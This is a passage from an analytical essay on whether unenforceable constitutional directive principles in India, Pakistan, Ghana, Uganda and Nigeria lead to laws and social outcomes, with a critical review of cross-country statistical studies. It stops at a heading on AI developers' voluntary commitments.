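Every goal in the table has led to some law, one of them within six years, so the view that unenforceable goals go unrealised is too strong for India. Its supporters were right to expect long delays. They were also right that compulsion would end the delay on schooling, as K. T. Shah had argued that governments would find the means only if compelled. Even so, the state had already brought most of the missing children into school by the time that compulsion took full effect.

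Of the three views, the view that the principles mainly reveal existing commitment explains the timing best. If it is right, laws should follow changes in who governs and should sometimes come before the constitutional text, and this happened repeatedly. Madras restricted alcohol in 1937, Congress opposed the zamindars before 1950, and citations of the principles in statutes rose sharply under Indira Gandhi. Prohibition is especially strong evidence, because state after state adopted or dropped a ban while the clause stayed the same.

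The political view predicts much of the same pattern, including the early success of cow protection over schooling. Evidence that the text itself mattered would be a politician giving way to it against his own preferences, which is rarer. Narendra Modi mocked the employment guarantee in 2015 as a monument to Congress's failure, but his government kept it for another decade and then replaced it with one that was longer on paper. There is little sign that Article 41 itself restrained him. He was probably responding to the tens of millions of households that used the scheme, and they were defending a statute that paid them wages.

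Schooling is the only case in the table where the constitutional text demonstrably changed what happened later. Without Article 45, the judges in 1993 would not have had the age limit they adopted or the missed deadline they held against the state, and the papers behind the 2002 amendment rely heavily on both. Elected politicians wrote the amendment, which partly supports the political view, but they had left the goal unmet for decades and acted after a court had attached it to an enforceable right.

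## What reporting duties, courts and statutes add

India's goal of free schooling gained legal force when judges tied it to the right to life, which people could already enforce in court. Other countries also back their directive principles with measures outside the text of the goals. The weakest measure requires the government to report its progress but not to make any. Judges can do more by interpreting enforceable rights in light of a goal. A legislature can do the most, because a statute can specify who must do what for whom.

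### Annual reports and their readers

Since 1973, Article 29 of Pakistan's constitution has required the president to have a report laid before parliament every year on the "observance and implementation" of the principles of policy, Pakistan's name for directive principles. Provincial governors must do the same for their assemblies, and each legislature must provide for a debate. Article 30 removes much of the pressure to comply, because each organ of the state decides for itself whether it is following the principles and nobody can sue over a breach.

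Officials did write reports, but not always every year. The Cabinet Division, which is the federal cabinet's secretariat, compiled a single *Report on Observance and Implementation of Principles of Policy* for the five years to mid-2018. The term of the government it describes ended in May 2018, so the report cannot have reached parliament while that government was in office. The Cabinet Division also covered 2018 to 2020 in one volume, but its 2020–21 report covers a single year.

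Ministries supply the reports' contents, describing their own work. On the duty to help Muslims live by Islamic principles, the five-year volume lists prayer areas in offices, adjusted hours during Ramadan and wide mattresses for pilgrims. More usefully, it records that in 2015–16 officials could not distribute some money from zakat, a religious levy for the poor, in the tribal areas because the committees that hand it out did not exist. Another principle directs the state to eliminate riba, or interest, "as early as possible". The volume also reports that Islamic banking made up 11.4 per cent of the banking system by 2016–17, which shows that the goal was still distant after more than forty years.

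Some politicians did use the reports. When the Senate debated one in May 2015, opposition senators argued that Pakistan had drifted from a welfare state to one preoccupied with security (The Express Tribune, 2015). That is political enforcement, but any one minister would find it hard to answer a complaint about six decades of policy. Six years later, four campaigners asked the Supreme Court to order the president and the provincial governors to present their reports. Their petition, quoted in Dawn's *SC moved for joint session on principles of policy* (2021), called the failure to do so "an act of fraud". This was only an allegation, but the campaigners wanted to read the reports and believed that they could not.

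The government eventually became dissatisfied with the reports too, and after 52 years the clearest result of the reporting duty was a plan to improve them. In December 2024 the cabinet set up a committee to identify the "deficiencies and inadequacies" of the reporting system, according to a notice from Pakistan's Cabinet Division (2024). Ahsan Iqbal, the planning minister who chaired it, said there had been no clear framework for carrying out the principles. *Framework to enforce ‘Principles of Policy’ in the making* (Abbasi, 2025) reports that the government planned performance indicators for every public institution. Nearly a year later, according to APP's *Ahsan Iqbal urges results-oriented reporting on constitutional principles*, Iqbal told a workshop that ministries usually submitted standard reports with no system for checking outcomes.

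Article 34 of Ghana's 1992 constitution imposes a similar duty. At least once a year, the president must tell parliament what the government has done towards the principles, particularly on human rights, the economy, work, health care and education. Uganda's president must report annually to both parliament and the nation. Nepal's 2015 constitution requires an annual government report and provides for a parliamentary committee to monitor whether the state is implementing the principles.

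Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of how regularly these three governments report, or of whether any report has changed a budget or a bill. Ghana's and Uganda's presidents also give parliament a yearly state-of-the-nation address, and a general speech about the government's successes could easily replace an account of each principle.

In the critics' inequality, a report can raise p, the chance that somebody imposes a penalty for neglect, because it makes neglect easier to notice. It has little effect on c, the size of the penalty, unless the reader has some power over the writer. Nepal's committee at least makes particular legislators responsible for reading the reports. Shankar and Tyagi go further, proposing an independent institution in India to enforce social and economic rights.

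### Indian courts from Madras to Minerva Mills

Shankar and Tyagi recount that Krishna Chandra Sharma proposed to India's Constituent Assembly voiding any law that violated the directive principles. This would have given judges a limited role. They could have struck down a law that worked against primary education, but could not have ordered the state to open a school. The Assembly did not adopt his proposal, and the Supreme Court soon ranked the principles below enforceable rights.

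The ruling came in 1951 in *State of Madras v. Champakam Dorairajan*. Madras divided places at its medical and engineering colleges by community. Of every fourteen places, six went to non-Brahmin Hindus, two to Brahmins and one to Muslims. The state defended the quotas with Article 46, a directive principle on the educational interests of weaker groups. The judges held that the quotas violated the right not to be refused admission on grounds of religion or caste. They wrote that directive principles "have to conform to and run as subsidiary to" the fundamental rights. The governing party supported the goal, and about ten weeks later Parliament amended the constitution so that states could make special provision for disadvantaged classes.

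Indira Gandhi's government later tried to reverse the ranking. After the Supreme Court struck down its nationalisation of banks in 1970, parliament passed the 25th Amendment. The amendment protected laws that pursued two directive principles, on distributing material resources and preventing concentrated wealth, from challenges based on equality, property and certain freedoms such as the right to carry on a business. It also barred judges from reviewing whether a law that claimed to pursue those principles did so. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the Court upheld the protection but struck down the bar on review.

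In 1976, during the Emergency, parliament extended the protection to laws pursuing any directive principle. The owners of Minerva Mills, a textile company that the government had nationalised, challenged the extension. In 1980 the Court struck it down four to one, holding that the constitution rests on a balance between rights and principles, so parliament could not give either complete priority. The narrower protection survived, and a nine-judge bench confirmed in November 2024 that it was still in force.

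For thirty years, then, Indian judges mostly argued over how far a directive principle could defend a law that a legislature had already passed.

### Social goals inside the right to life

In the late 1970s and 1980s, judges began to widen the right to life and personal liberty in Article 21 to help people whose governments had passed no such law. They also relaxed the rules on who could sue, so that campaigners could bring public interest cases for people too poor to bring their own. *A Comparative Analysis of the Non-Justiciability Clauses* (Okolocha, Mustapha and Ogbu, 2026) presents these changes as a practical way to reconcile unenforceable principles with enforceable rights.

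Some of the Supreme Court's famous statements required the state to do very little. In *Francis Coralie Mullin* (1981), the Court said that the right to life included necessities such as adequate nutrition, clothing and shelter, but the case was about a prisoner's access to her lawyer and family. In *Olga Tellis* (1985), people living on Bombay's pavements argued that they would lose their work if evicted. The Court used two directive principles, on livelihood and the right to work, to find a right to livelihood within Article 21. It then allowed the city to evict them after the monsoon, with alternative sites for some.

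An order on school meals did far more. In 2001 the People's Union for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, sued over hunger in districts near overflowing government grain stores. It relied on the right to life and on Article 47, the directive principle on nutrition. That November the Supreme Court ordered states to serve a cooked midday meal in government primary schools, and most complied over the next few years. As with medicines in Brazil, the court forced governments to extend something the state already knew how to do. Tamil Nadu had run a large meal programme since 1982, and a national scheme already existed, although many states handed out dry grain instead of cooking it.

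Shankar and Mehta's figures describe typical cases better than these landmarks do. The claimants' 81 per cent success rate over 382 cases means about 309 wins in 58 years, or five a year in a country that had passed a billion people by the end of the period. The high rate may partly reflect which cases lawyers thought worth bringing. The count also gives every win equal weight, though one order on school meals can reach millions of children and another may settle a single family's claim. Their finding that the people who gained were mostly lower-middle or middle class is easier to interpret, because taking a case to a High Court costs money, and collecting what a judge has awarded takes time and information. India's looser rules on who may sue reduce only the cost of getting to court.

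Indian judges might have reached similar results without directive principles. In *Shehla Zia v. WAPDA* (1994), residents of Islamabad objected to a high-voltage grid station near their homes. Pakistan's Supreme Court read protection from environmental hazards into the right to life, although the country's principles of policy did not mention the environment. A court willing to interpret "life" broadly can do so without a matching goal. India's directive principles did clearly contribute details that cannot be derived from the word "life", such as the age limit in the schooling case.

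### Ghana, Uganda and Nigeria

Ghana's constitution includes the judiciary among the institutions that its directive principles should guide, and no clause bars courts from enforcing the principles. Judges disagreed during the 1990s about whether they were enforceable. In 2008, in *Ghana Lotto Operators Association v. National Lottery Authority*, the Supreme Court adopted a presumption of justiciability, under which courts treat a directive principle as enforceable unless its nature makes it unsuitable for judges to apply.

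Private lottery operators won this presumption in a challenge to a state monopoly. They relied on a principle that calls for ample opportunity for individual initiative in the economy. The Court agreed to consider the principle but found that the monopoly did not breach it, so the operators lost. Ghana took about fifteen years to establish that someone could sue over these goals, and the case that established it had nothing to do with schools, clinics or wages. Allowing lawsuits over the principles lets anyone who can afford a lawyer use them, including businesses.

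Uganda has a clearer welfare case. A 2005 amendment declared that the country should be governed according to its national objectives and required parliament to pass laws to that end. Campaigners sued in 2011 over the deaths of two women in childbirth at public hospitals. The Constitutional Court first refused to hear the case because it raised political questions, but the Supreme Court sent it back. In 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled for the campaigners, relying partly on the objectives. It ordered the government to budget enough money for maternal care and to give parliament an audit of maternal health. Unlike the president's annual report, the audit had a specific subject and a due date, and was required by a court order.

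Nigerian judges have much less room. Section 13 of the 1999 constitution requires every organ of government, including the judiciary, to observe and apply Chapter II, which contains the directive principles. But section 6(6)(c) bars the courts from deciding whether anyone has done so. In *Okogie v. Attorney-General of Lagos State* (1981), a dispute over the state's plan to abolish private primary schools, the Court of Appeal interpreted the same two clauses in the 1979 constitution. It borrowed the Indian formula from *Champakam* and said that the legislature or the electorate should judge any breach. Ayewoh-Odiase, in *Recalibrating the Directive Principles of State Policy as an Enforceable Component*, notes that later decisions described the principles as "mere declarations".

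Okolocha and colleagues blame this record on judicial restraint as well as the constitution's wording. They contrast Nigerian judges' literal reading with Indian judges' concern for social justice, and think Nigeria could learn from India. They acknowledge exceptions. In 2024, for example, the federal government sued the 36 states, and the Supreme Court ordered that federal money go directly to local governments.

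Differences in constitutional wording probably help explain why courts treat directive principles differently. India's Article 37 bars courts only from enforcing the principles, so a judge may still consult them while enforcing something else. Nigerian courts may not even consider whether the government has complied with them. Pakistan's Article 30 is almost as strict. According to *Constitutionalism of Directive Principles of State Policy in Pakistan and India* (Ali, 2020), no Pakistani court has enforced the principles, though judges may use them to interpret other provisions.

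Ireland fits this pattern too, since its constitution bars courts from taking cognisance of the principles at all. This weakens the cultural explanation that Kenny and Musgrove McCann offer for why Irish judges obeyed. Irish judges may have respected the limit on their power more than Indian judges did partly because their constitution states it more firmly. But wording alone doesn't explain how judges behave, since Indian judges read Article 37 cautiously for almost thirty years and then boldly, without any change in its text.

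### How a Nigerian statute can make a barred goal enforceable

The bar in section 6(6)(c) applies "except as otherwise provided by this Constitution", and another part of the constitution lets the National Assembly, Nigeria's federal parliament, set up authorities to promote and enforce observance of the principles. Parliament can therefore pass a statute that turns a goal that courts cannot enforce into an ordinary legal duty. Courts can then apply the statute without judging whether the government has followed Chapter II.

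The Supreme Court accepted this route in 2002, in *Attorney-General of Ondo State v. Attorney-General of the Federation*. In 2000 the National Assembly had passed an anti-corruption law that created a federal commission and applied to officials throughout the country. Ondo State argued that the Assembly had no power to intervene in the states' affairs in this way. The federal government cited a directive principle that requires government to abolish corrupt practices and abuse of power. The court held that the Assembly could legislate to carry out that principle, and upheld most of the act.

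Chapter II had an unusual effect here. Although it was unenforceable and could not compel a government to act, it enlarged the power of one that wanted to. President Obasanjo had taken office in 1999 promising to fight corruption, so the idea did not come from the constitution, but Chapter II gave the federal parliament a legal basis for reaching state officials whom a narrower law might have missed.

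The legislature did something similar for schooling. Section 18 of the constitution promises free schooling only "as and when practicable". The basic education act of 2004 drops that qualification and requires every government in Nigeria to provide free, compulsory schooling through primary and junior secondary level. Under the act, parents who keep their children at home can be penalized. In 2017 a Federal High Court judge ruled that the act had made free basic education an enforceable right, regardless of whether Chapter II is itself enforceable.

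The political commitment again came before the legal text. Nigeria's Western Region introduced free primary schooling in 1955, and a military government launched a national scheme in 1976, three years before the country had directive principles. In 1999 Obasanjo announced the programme that the 2004 act later put into law.

The act has not brought every child into school either. UNICEF has estimated that about 10.5 million Nigerian children aged five to fourteen are out of school. This is partly because the federal government pays each state a grant for school buildings and equipment only if the state contributes an equal amount, and states have left large sums unclaimed. A parent can now sue, but winning does not provide the state's contribution.

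Another Nigerian statute covers many of the goals in Chapter II but does not depend on it. In 1983 Nigeria made the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a treaty that covers health, work and education, part of its domestic law. Ayewoh-Odiase calls the Charter a powerful tool for getting round the bar on enforcing Chapter II and reports that courts have used it to protect those rights. He also warns that it ranks below the constitution and does not automatically make the directive principles enforceable. Chapter II contributes little to claimants' wins under the Charter, since the treaty would contain the same rights if Nigeria had no directive principles.

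Legal scholars were still proposing reforms in 2026. That January, Okolocha and colleagues urged Nigeria to reinterpret or reform the bar on court enforcement. Ayewoh-Odiase wants to amend Chapter II and add independent commissions, compulsory progress reports and more open budgeting. Pakistan's experience suggests that the reports would add little unless the commissions could act on them. An amendment would need two-thirds of both federal houses and of the state assemblies, so many of the politicians it would expose to lawsuits would have to support it. Passing statutes one goal at a time is slower but needs only ordinary majorities.

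### Who deserves the credit

Critics of unenforceable goals can argue that, in most of these cases, little happened until someone added the legal force that the framers had left out, and the delays support this argument.

| Goal | In the constitution from | What made it binding | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria: ending corruption | 1979 | Statute, 2000 | 21 |
| Nigeria: free basic education | 1979 | Statute, 2004 | 25 |
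| Uganda: maternal health care | 1995 | Court ruling, 2020 | 25 |
| India: livelihood | 1950 | Court ruling, 1985 | 35 |
| Pakistan: free schooling | 1973 | Constitutional amendment, 2010 | 37 |
| India: nutrition, through school meals | 1950 | Court order, 2001 | 51 |

The original text of Pakistan's constitution promised free secondary education "within minimum possible period". The 2010 amendment gave children aged five to sixteen an enforceable right to free schooling, but more than twenty million children in that age group were still out of school over a decade later.

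The table overstates Nigeria's delay in acting on corruption. Soldiers governed the country from the end of 1983 until 1999, so an elected parliament had far fewer than 21 years in which to act. The table also understates the typical delay, because it contains only goals that somebody eventually made binding. Most directive principles have never become binding, and their delays are still growing.

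Defenders can answer that a clause may be useful without being sufficient. How useful a particular directive principle was depends on what the judge or legislature took from it. Chapter II provided part of the legal authority for the federal anti-corruption law, and India's judges took an age limit and a missed deadline from the goal on schooling. In both cases, the text supplied something specific that would otherwise have been missing. In *Olga Tellis*, the judges used the directive principles to support a conclusion they could probably have reached from the right to life alone, so the principles deserve less credit there.

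The clause can also discourage judges from protecting the same goals through enforceable rights. Without Chapter II, Nigeria's constitution would have no section 6(6)(c) shielding the chapter from the courts, and a bold judge might have read schooling into the right to life, as Indian judges did. Instead, the chapter marks out subjects that judges are to leave alone. Irish judges have similarly cited Article 45 as a reason for finding no constitutional right to social welfare. But Nigerian judges have generally been cautious and might not have used the extra freedom.

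The critics are right that these goals needed help, but the text could still matter when help came. It added most when it was specific and when someone with legal power already wanted to use it. Drafters could make the text more specific, but they had little control over whether anyone with legal power wanted to use it.

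## Whether enforceable wording changes outcomes across countries

Most constitutions now contain social rights, but far fewer let people sue over them. Chilton and Versteeg, in a draft of *Rights without Resources*, report that by 2012, 81 per cent of constitutions included a right to education, 71 per cent a right to health care, 63 per cent a right to social security and 39 per cent a right to housing. In *Do Social Rights Affect Social Outcomes?*, Bjørnskov and Mchangama (2013) counted about 75 states with a comprehensive set of such rights, of which 37 made some or all of them enforceable. *Justiciable and Aspirational Economic and Social Rights in National Constitutions* (2019) reports that social rights became more common and more likely to be enforceable between 2000 and 2016.

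Researchers can compare many constitutions to see whether people are better off where social goals are enforceable than where they are only aspirations. These statistical comparisons can show whether cases such as Indian schooling or Ugandan maternal care are part of a wider pattern, but they cannot explain any one country's record.

### Poverty under each kind of wording

Minkler and Prakash set out to code the constitutions of 201 countries for their 2015 working paper. They looked for 16 provisions, including rights to food, housing, work and free primary schooling, and classed each one they found as enforceable law or a directive principle. A provision counted as enforceable only if its wording allowed citizens to sue, bound the state, or guaranteed the entitlement. By this test, 44 per cent of countries had directive principles and 23 per cent had enforceable rights. The average constitution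 contained about five directive principles and fewer than one enforceable right.

Minkler and Prakash's weaker category is much wider than the directive principles of Ireland or India. It includes any right that a constitution merely acknowledges, even if nothing in the text stops a court from applying it. For example, they class as a directive principle the statement in Albania's constitution that citizens "enjoy in an equal manner the right to health care from the state". They also say that South Africa's provisions on housing and health care fail their test for enforceable language, although Irene Grootboom won her case under one of them. "Aspirational wording" is a better name for this category, since courts can apply many of its provisions.

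The outcome was the share of people living on less than two dollars a day, which averaged about 35 per cent across the only 119 countries with figures. The simplest regressions imply that this share averaged 41 per cent in the 71 countries with aspirational wording, 24 per cent in the 36 with enforceable wording, and 31 per cent in the 12 with neither.

Those group sizes can be worked out from the published averages. Minkler and Prakash count no country in this sample as having both kinds of wording, although they note that several constitutions mix them. Their estimate of the effect of aspirational wording compares those 71 countries with the other 48, three-quarters of which have enforceable rights. So the result is weak evidence on whether a country gains by adding a directive principle to a constitution that has no social rights. Only 12 countries in the sample have neither kind of wording,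 which is too few for that comparison when they differ in wealth, history and region.

The table gives their estimates of the difference in poverty, in percentage points.

| Method | Aspirational wording | Enforceable wording |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | +16.0 | −16.2 |
| Controls for population, rule of law and credit | +15.4 | −19.8 |
| Income and geography added | +2.4 (not significant) | −2.6 (not significant) |
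| Instrumental variable, all controls | +40.9 (not significant) | −25.4 |

In the first two rows, enforceable rights seem to go with much less poverty, but most of the difference disappears in the third. Minkler and Prakash attribute the change to geography, but the same step also adds income per head, which is much more obviously connected to how many people live on two dollars a day. They estimate that doubling a country's income goes with a fall in poverty of about 14 points. Countries with enforceable wording appear to have less poverty largely because they are richer or in different parts of the world.

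Controlling for income could hide a real effect if enforceable rights reduce poverty by making a country richer. They might do this over several decades by improving schooling. But Minkler and Prakash argue that the rights work by making policymakers fund anti-poverty programmes. If so, countries with enforceable rights should have less poverty than countries with similar incomes but without those rights.

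### Using British law as a substitute for a lottery

Their claim that enforceable wording causes lower poverty is based on the figure of −25.4. Simply comparing countries with different wording would not establish this, because constitutional wording was not assigned at random, and governments that already want to help the poor may be more willing to adopt enforceable rights. An instrumental variable is a substitute for random assignment. It must make one kind of wording more or less likely and have no other connection with the outcome.

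Minkler and Prakash use British legal origin, meaning a legal system derived from English common law, as an instrument. Colonies did not choose who colonised them, so their legal origin is at least not the result of a modern government's views on poverty. Minkler and Prakash expect common-law countries to adopt fewer social rights because that tradition emphasises limits on government, while the French civil-law tradition accepts a more active state.

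With all controls included, countries of British legal origin are 30 percentage points less likely to have enforceable wording, and the estimates imply that poverty in these countries is about 7.6 points higher. The method assumes that the shortage of enforceable rights explains the whole poverty gap. Dividing 7.6 by 0.30 therefore gives an estimate that having an enforceable right reduces poverty by about 25 points.

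They then use the same instrument in a separate regression for aspirational wording. The countries, controls and poverty gap are the same, but they now attribute the whole gap to aspirational wording. The two groups of countries differ by 18.6 percentage points in how often they use it, and dividing the poverty gap of 7.6 by 0.186 gives about 41. Each calculation is valid only if the other kind of wording has no effect on poverty. A single instrument cannot show how much of the gap is due to a lack of enforceable rights, how much to aspirational ones, and how much to neither.

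The 2015 paper also seems to contain an error. As printed, its results show British legal origin making both kinds of wording less likely. With those signs, one regression implies that countries of British legal origin have 7.6 points more poverty than others, and the other implies 7.6 points less, which cannot both be true of the same countries with the same controls. The simplest correction is that British legal origin makes aspirational wording more likely. That fits Khaitan's account of directive principles spreading through former British colonies, but not the theory that common-law countries resist social rights of every kind.

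Even for enforceable wording alone, the instrument is valid only if it affects poverty solely through the constitution. Minkler and Prakash defend this assumption by citing critics of the idea that common law helps financial markets grow. One of them, the legal scholar Kenneth Dam, observes that common-law countries also rely on written codes for companies and bankruptcy. But this defense covers only finance. If civil-law countries accept a more active state, as Minkler and Prakash argue when they explain why the instrument should work, they may also do more for the poor under ordinary statutes. Chilton and Versteeg similarly object that earlier research has linked legal origin directly to human rights outcomes and to how courts enforce the law.

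The estimates are also implausibly large. A 25-point cut would remove more than two-thirds of average poverty, and is about ten times the estimate from the ordinary regression with the same controls. Minkler and Prakash suggest that the ordinary estimate is too small because a yes-or-no measure captures constitutional rights crudely. Some error is likely, since their two coders initially disagreed on 17.5 per cent of provisions, but error would have to make up most of the variation in the measure to explain a tenfold difference.

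The health results are harder still to believe. They come from repeating the analysis with disability-adjusted life years, a measure of healthy life lost to illness and early death. Having an enforceable right was estimated to reduce the loss by 23,943 years per 100,000 people, while the average loss across 187 countries was 24,484. Taken literally, the estimate means that an enforceable clause on any social right, such as unemployment insurance, would prevent almost the average country's entire burden of disease. A likelier explanation is that British legal origin is correlated with something else that affects health. One candidate is southern Africa's HIV epidemic, which was most severe in a group of countries that were mostly once under British rule. A single control for the whole of Africa would not account for that difference within the continent.

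Economists also check how strongly an instrument predicts what it is supposed to predict, and often look for an F-statistic of at least 10. The F-statistic is 16.55 for enforceable wording but only 3.54 for aspirational wording, so the aspirational estimate of +40.9 is almost no evidence that directive principles do harm. When Minkler and Prakash replaced the yes-or-no measure of enforceable wording with an index that combined several rights, the F-statistic fell to 3.47 and the effect on poverty was no longer significant. With a simple count of enforceable rights, the effect was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level.

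The version Minkler and Prakash published in 2017 covers 195 countries and reaches the same main conclusions. They report that the results also hold for indices of rights, which is a stronger claim than the 2015 figures support. They still use legal origin as the instrument, so the same objection applies.

### A rival reading of the same constitutions

Coding a constitution takes judgment, so coders can reach opposite conclusions about whether a right is enforceable. Kaletski, Minkler and colleagues (2014), in *Does Constitutionalizing Economic and Social Rights Promote their Fulfillment?*, compared the data behind the poverty study with a database from the Toronto Initiative for Economic and Social Rights. In Minkler and Prakash's data, Albania's right to health care is coded as aspirational and Chile's as enforceable, while in the Toronto database the codings are reversed. For the five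 rights that both cover, the correlation between the two codings ranges from 0.38 for education to 0.74 for housing, where 1 means perfect agreement.

The choice of coding changes the results. Kaletski and colleagues measured how well countries meet their social obligations with an index that compares each country with the best result achieved at its level of income. If 76 per cent of a country's children finish primary school, for example, and the best result at its income level is 95 per cent, the country scores 80. This is fairer to poor countries than a raw completion rate, and a rich country that does little with its money will score badly.

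Using the original coding, Kaletski and colleagues found that countries with enforceable wording scored higher on the overall index. The link disappeared once they allowed for differences between Asia, Africa, Latin America and the rest of the world. They suggest that governments may copy both constitutional language and social policy from their neighbours. Only the health score remained higher in countries with enforceable wording, by about 9.6 points, or 13 per cent. Aspirational wording was not systematically linked to scores, although countries with it did worse on food.

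With the Toronto coding, enforceable rights went with better scores only on education. The link with health disappeared, and in some versions countries with aspirational wording scored higher on the overall index and on the right to work. The right-to-work result conflicts with the poverty study, because that score is based on the share of people living above two dollars a day. Even under the original coding, Kaletski and colleagues found no clear connection between enforceable wording and that score. Minkler and Prakash, who did the poverty study, were also two of Kaletski's three co-authors, and the conflict comes from using different methods and reading the same constitutions differently.

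Kaletski and colleagues defend their coding as more cautious because it classes fewer provisions as enforceable. But a cautious reading of the text may not accurately reflect what courts do. People may have won many lawsuits under a weakly worded clause and none under a "guarantee". Both research teams acknowledge that they measured the strength of the language because they could not measure enforcement in every country.

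### Whether governments spend more

Poverty changes slowly and for many reasons that a government does not control. Chilton and Versteeg therefore looked at public spending, which a government can change in a single budget. If a constitutional right to education makes ministers take schools more seriously, one would expect them to spend somewhat more on education.

Chilton and Versteeg's draft covers 186 countries, with education spending from 1970 to 2012 and health spending from 1995 to 2012. Countries with a constitutional right to education or health spent a smaller share of national income on that service than countries without the right, but the groups differed in many other ways. So they paired observations that were similar in income, age structure, democracy, war and several other respects, but in which only one country had the right. To try to separate the effect of a right from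 a country's general tendency to put rights in its constitution, they also used its choices on 87 constitutional rights to estimate how likely it was to adopt the one being studied.

A right to education was associated with extra spending of 0.03 per cent of national income, and a right to health care with 0.02 per cent. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Chilton and Versteeg set 0.5 per cent of national income as the smallest meaningful effect and concluded that their results ruled out an effect that large. The final version of the study, Chilton and Versteeg (2017), extends the rights data to 196 countries and reaches the same conclusion.

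The study's main model is less decisive than it looks, because it controls for the previous year's spending. Its estimate therefore covers only the spending added in a single year, most of which would carry over into the next. By the model's figures, 0.03 per cent a year would eventually build up to almost 0.5 per cent for education. A simpler version avoids this problem by leaving out past spending and comparing each country with its own trend. It gives a fall of 0.08 per cent for education and a rise of 0.16 per cent for health, and the plausible ranges for both exclude a rise of 0.5 per cent or more. This supports the study's conclusion better, though a right that raised spending very gradually over several decades could still be hard to distinguish from the trend.

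They also tested whether the wording mattered, first by excluding clauses that only set a goal for the government, such as "the government shall ensure that everyone has access to education", and then by excluding rights that a constitution expressly keeps out of court, as India's does. If weak clauses had obscured the effect of strong ones, the remaining rights should have been associated with clearly higher spending. Education spending rose slightly in their main model, by 0.05 or 0.06 per cent of national income, but other versions did not confirm this. Of the 20 estimates in these two tests, two were significantly positive and three were significantly negative.

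These tests suggest that enforceable wording does not raise total spending much. They are weaker evidence about directive principles, because countries with weak clauses were moved into the comparison group with countries that had no such right. If directive principles raised spending a little, the comparison group would spend more, and the effect of the stronger rights would look smaller than it was.

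A right can also change who benefits from spending without changing the total. When a court orders a hospital to treat one patient, the money may come from another patient's care. Chilton and Versteeg cite research on Colombia and Brazil suggesting that such cases often benefit people who can afford to go to court. But moving money towards the middle class would not explain a large fall in extreme poverty. If Minkler and Prakash are right about poverty, governments must have reduced it by using existing budgets much better or by spending more on something these figures leave out. Chilton and Versteeg also found no increase in housing or social security spending in a smaller set of countries.

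### Before and after a right arrives

Bjørnskov and Mchangama tested whether a country's outcomes depart from their earlier trend after it adopts a social right, rather than whether countries with such rights differ from those without. They studied rights to education, health and social security in 160 countries from 1960 to 2010, and tested separately whether it mattered that courts could enforce them. Comparing a country with its own earlier trend rules out the influence of fixed differences between countries, such as location or colonial history.

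They found no robust benefit, whether the rights were enforceable or not. In the 2013 version, life expectancy improved after countries adopted a right to health, but this result disappears if either El Salvador or Uruguay is excluded. Immunisation also rose over five-year periods. They describe the effect of unenforceable health rights on immunisation as weakly positive, which is one of the few statistical results in favour of aspirational wording, but it disappears if either Djibouti or El Salvador is excluded. The apparent benefit of enforceable health rights for immunisation came from a few Latin American countries.

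Bjørnskov and Mchangama found that child mortality in developing countries rose for a time after the adoption of enforceable health rights. Schooling fell in the medium term after countries adopted a right to education, whether or not the right was enforceable, and the result held when any single country was excluded. Inflation also rose, and the published version of the paper (2019) adds harm to civil rights. They suggest that governments may divert money and staff to meet new obligations, leaving less for existing pupils, for example.

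That explanation is hard to reconcile with their main measure of schooling, which is the average years of education among people over 25. A child who starts school at seven because of a new right will not count toward that average for another 18 years, and neither will a classmate whose lessons get worse. So the right's effect on primary schools can hardly explain a fall within five years. Something else was probably happening at the same time. Countries often write constitutions after a war, a coup or the fall of a dictatorship, which can drive out educated people, raise prices and disrupt hospitals. Such upheavals could easily cause both the adoption of a right and a change in a country's long-run trend, although Bjørnskov and Mchangama argue that the two are unlikely to coincide.

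The same objection applies to good results, since a new democratic government might adopt a right to health and build clinics because it wanted both. The lack of a robust benefit is more informative than the apparent harm, although upheaval could also have hidden a small benefit.

### Health care as a possible exception

Several studies do find some benefit from rights to health. Rosevear (2017), in *Realizing Social Rights*, examined 195 countries from 2000 to 2015 and found moderately strong evidence that such rights increase public spending on health care, but only limited evidence that they improve people's health. He also describes a study by Kavanagh of 144 countries, which linked a constitutional right to health with a small but statistically significant fall in deaths among children under five. Minkler and Prakash cite similar work by Matsuura, who found larger reductions in child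 mortality in more democratic countries.

Health may be different because courts can order existing clinics to supply a drug, as they did in Brazil. Matsuura's result also fits the view that rights work through politics, because voters and campaigners can put more pressure on a democratic government. But Chilton and Versteeg found no significant increase in health spending, and the health gains that Bjørnskov and Mchangama found depended on a few countries. Kavanagh and Matsuura only asked whether a constitution contained a right to health, so their results cannot show whether enforceable wording works better than aspirational wording.

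Rosevear distinguished aspirational rights to social security from enforceable ones. Countries with an aspirational right had lower income inequality after taxes and benefits, while those with an enforceable right had higher inequality, though he calls the second relationship "not particularly robust". These results are not enough to conclude that letting people sue makes a country less equal. Governments facing high inequality may be under more pressure to offer enforceable rights. Formal employees with pensions may also be better placed to use the courts than street traders without them.

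Rosevear found no compelling link between a constitutional right to education and public spending on education. He found limited evidence that the right was associated with higher primary enrolment outside civil-law countries. He had expected civil-law courts to affect individual claimants more than general policy, because their rulings usually don't bind later courts. In a common-law country, one successful case can change what the government owes everyone. This is another reason to doubt British legal origin as an instrument, since legal origin may affect how much a right achieves as well as whether a country adopts one.

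### What the statistics can support

Researchers have found little statistical evidence that aspirational wording improves people's lives. They have mostly found no link or a link with worse outcomes, apart from the fragile result on immunisation, Rosevear's result on inequality and a few results that depend on the Toronto coding. But they have not shown that the effect is zero. In the ordinary regression with all controls, Minkler and Prakash estimate that aspirational wording is associated with 2.4 points more poverty, with a 95 per cent range from about 3 points less to 8 points more. This method could therefore miss a 3-point fall in poverty, which would matter a great deal to the people concerned.

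The evidence that enforceable wording works better is disputed. In the same regression, the estimated range for enforceable wording runs from about 8 percentage points less poverty to 3 points more, which overlaps heavily with the range for aspirational wording. The claim of a large advantage depends on the instrumental variable. The poverty study therefore doesn't prove that directive principles fail because nobody can sue, or that making them enforceable would cut the poverty rate by 25 percentage points.

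These studies also provide little evidence about the first two levels of implementation, invocation and enactment. David Boyd, whose work Minkler and Prakash describe, found that 78 of the 92 countries with a constitutional right to a healthy environment had incorporated it into major legislation. But countries without such a right also passed environmental laws, so the count alone does not show what the right added.

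Countries that make an existing aspirational goal enforceable, as India did for schooling in 2002 and Pakistan in 2010, would provide a better test. Researchers could compare them with similar countries that kept the aspirational wording, and record how often people sued, whether courts were independent and whether governments obeyed rulings. If enforcement drives the gains, they should be largest where people win cases and officials comply. The comparison would need to start many years before the change, because enrolment in India was already rising before 2002.

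## What AI developers have done with their voluntary commitments

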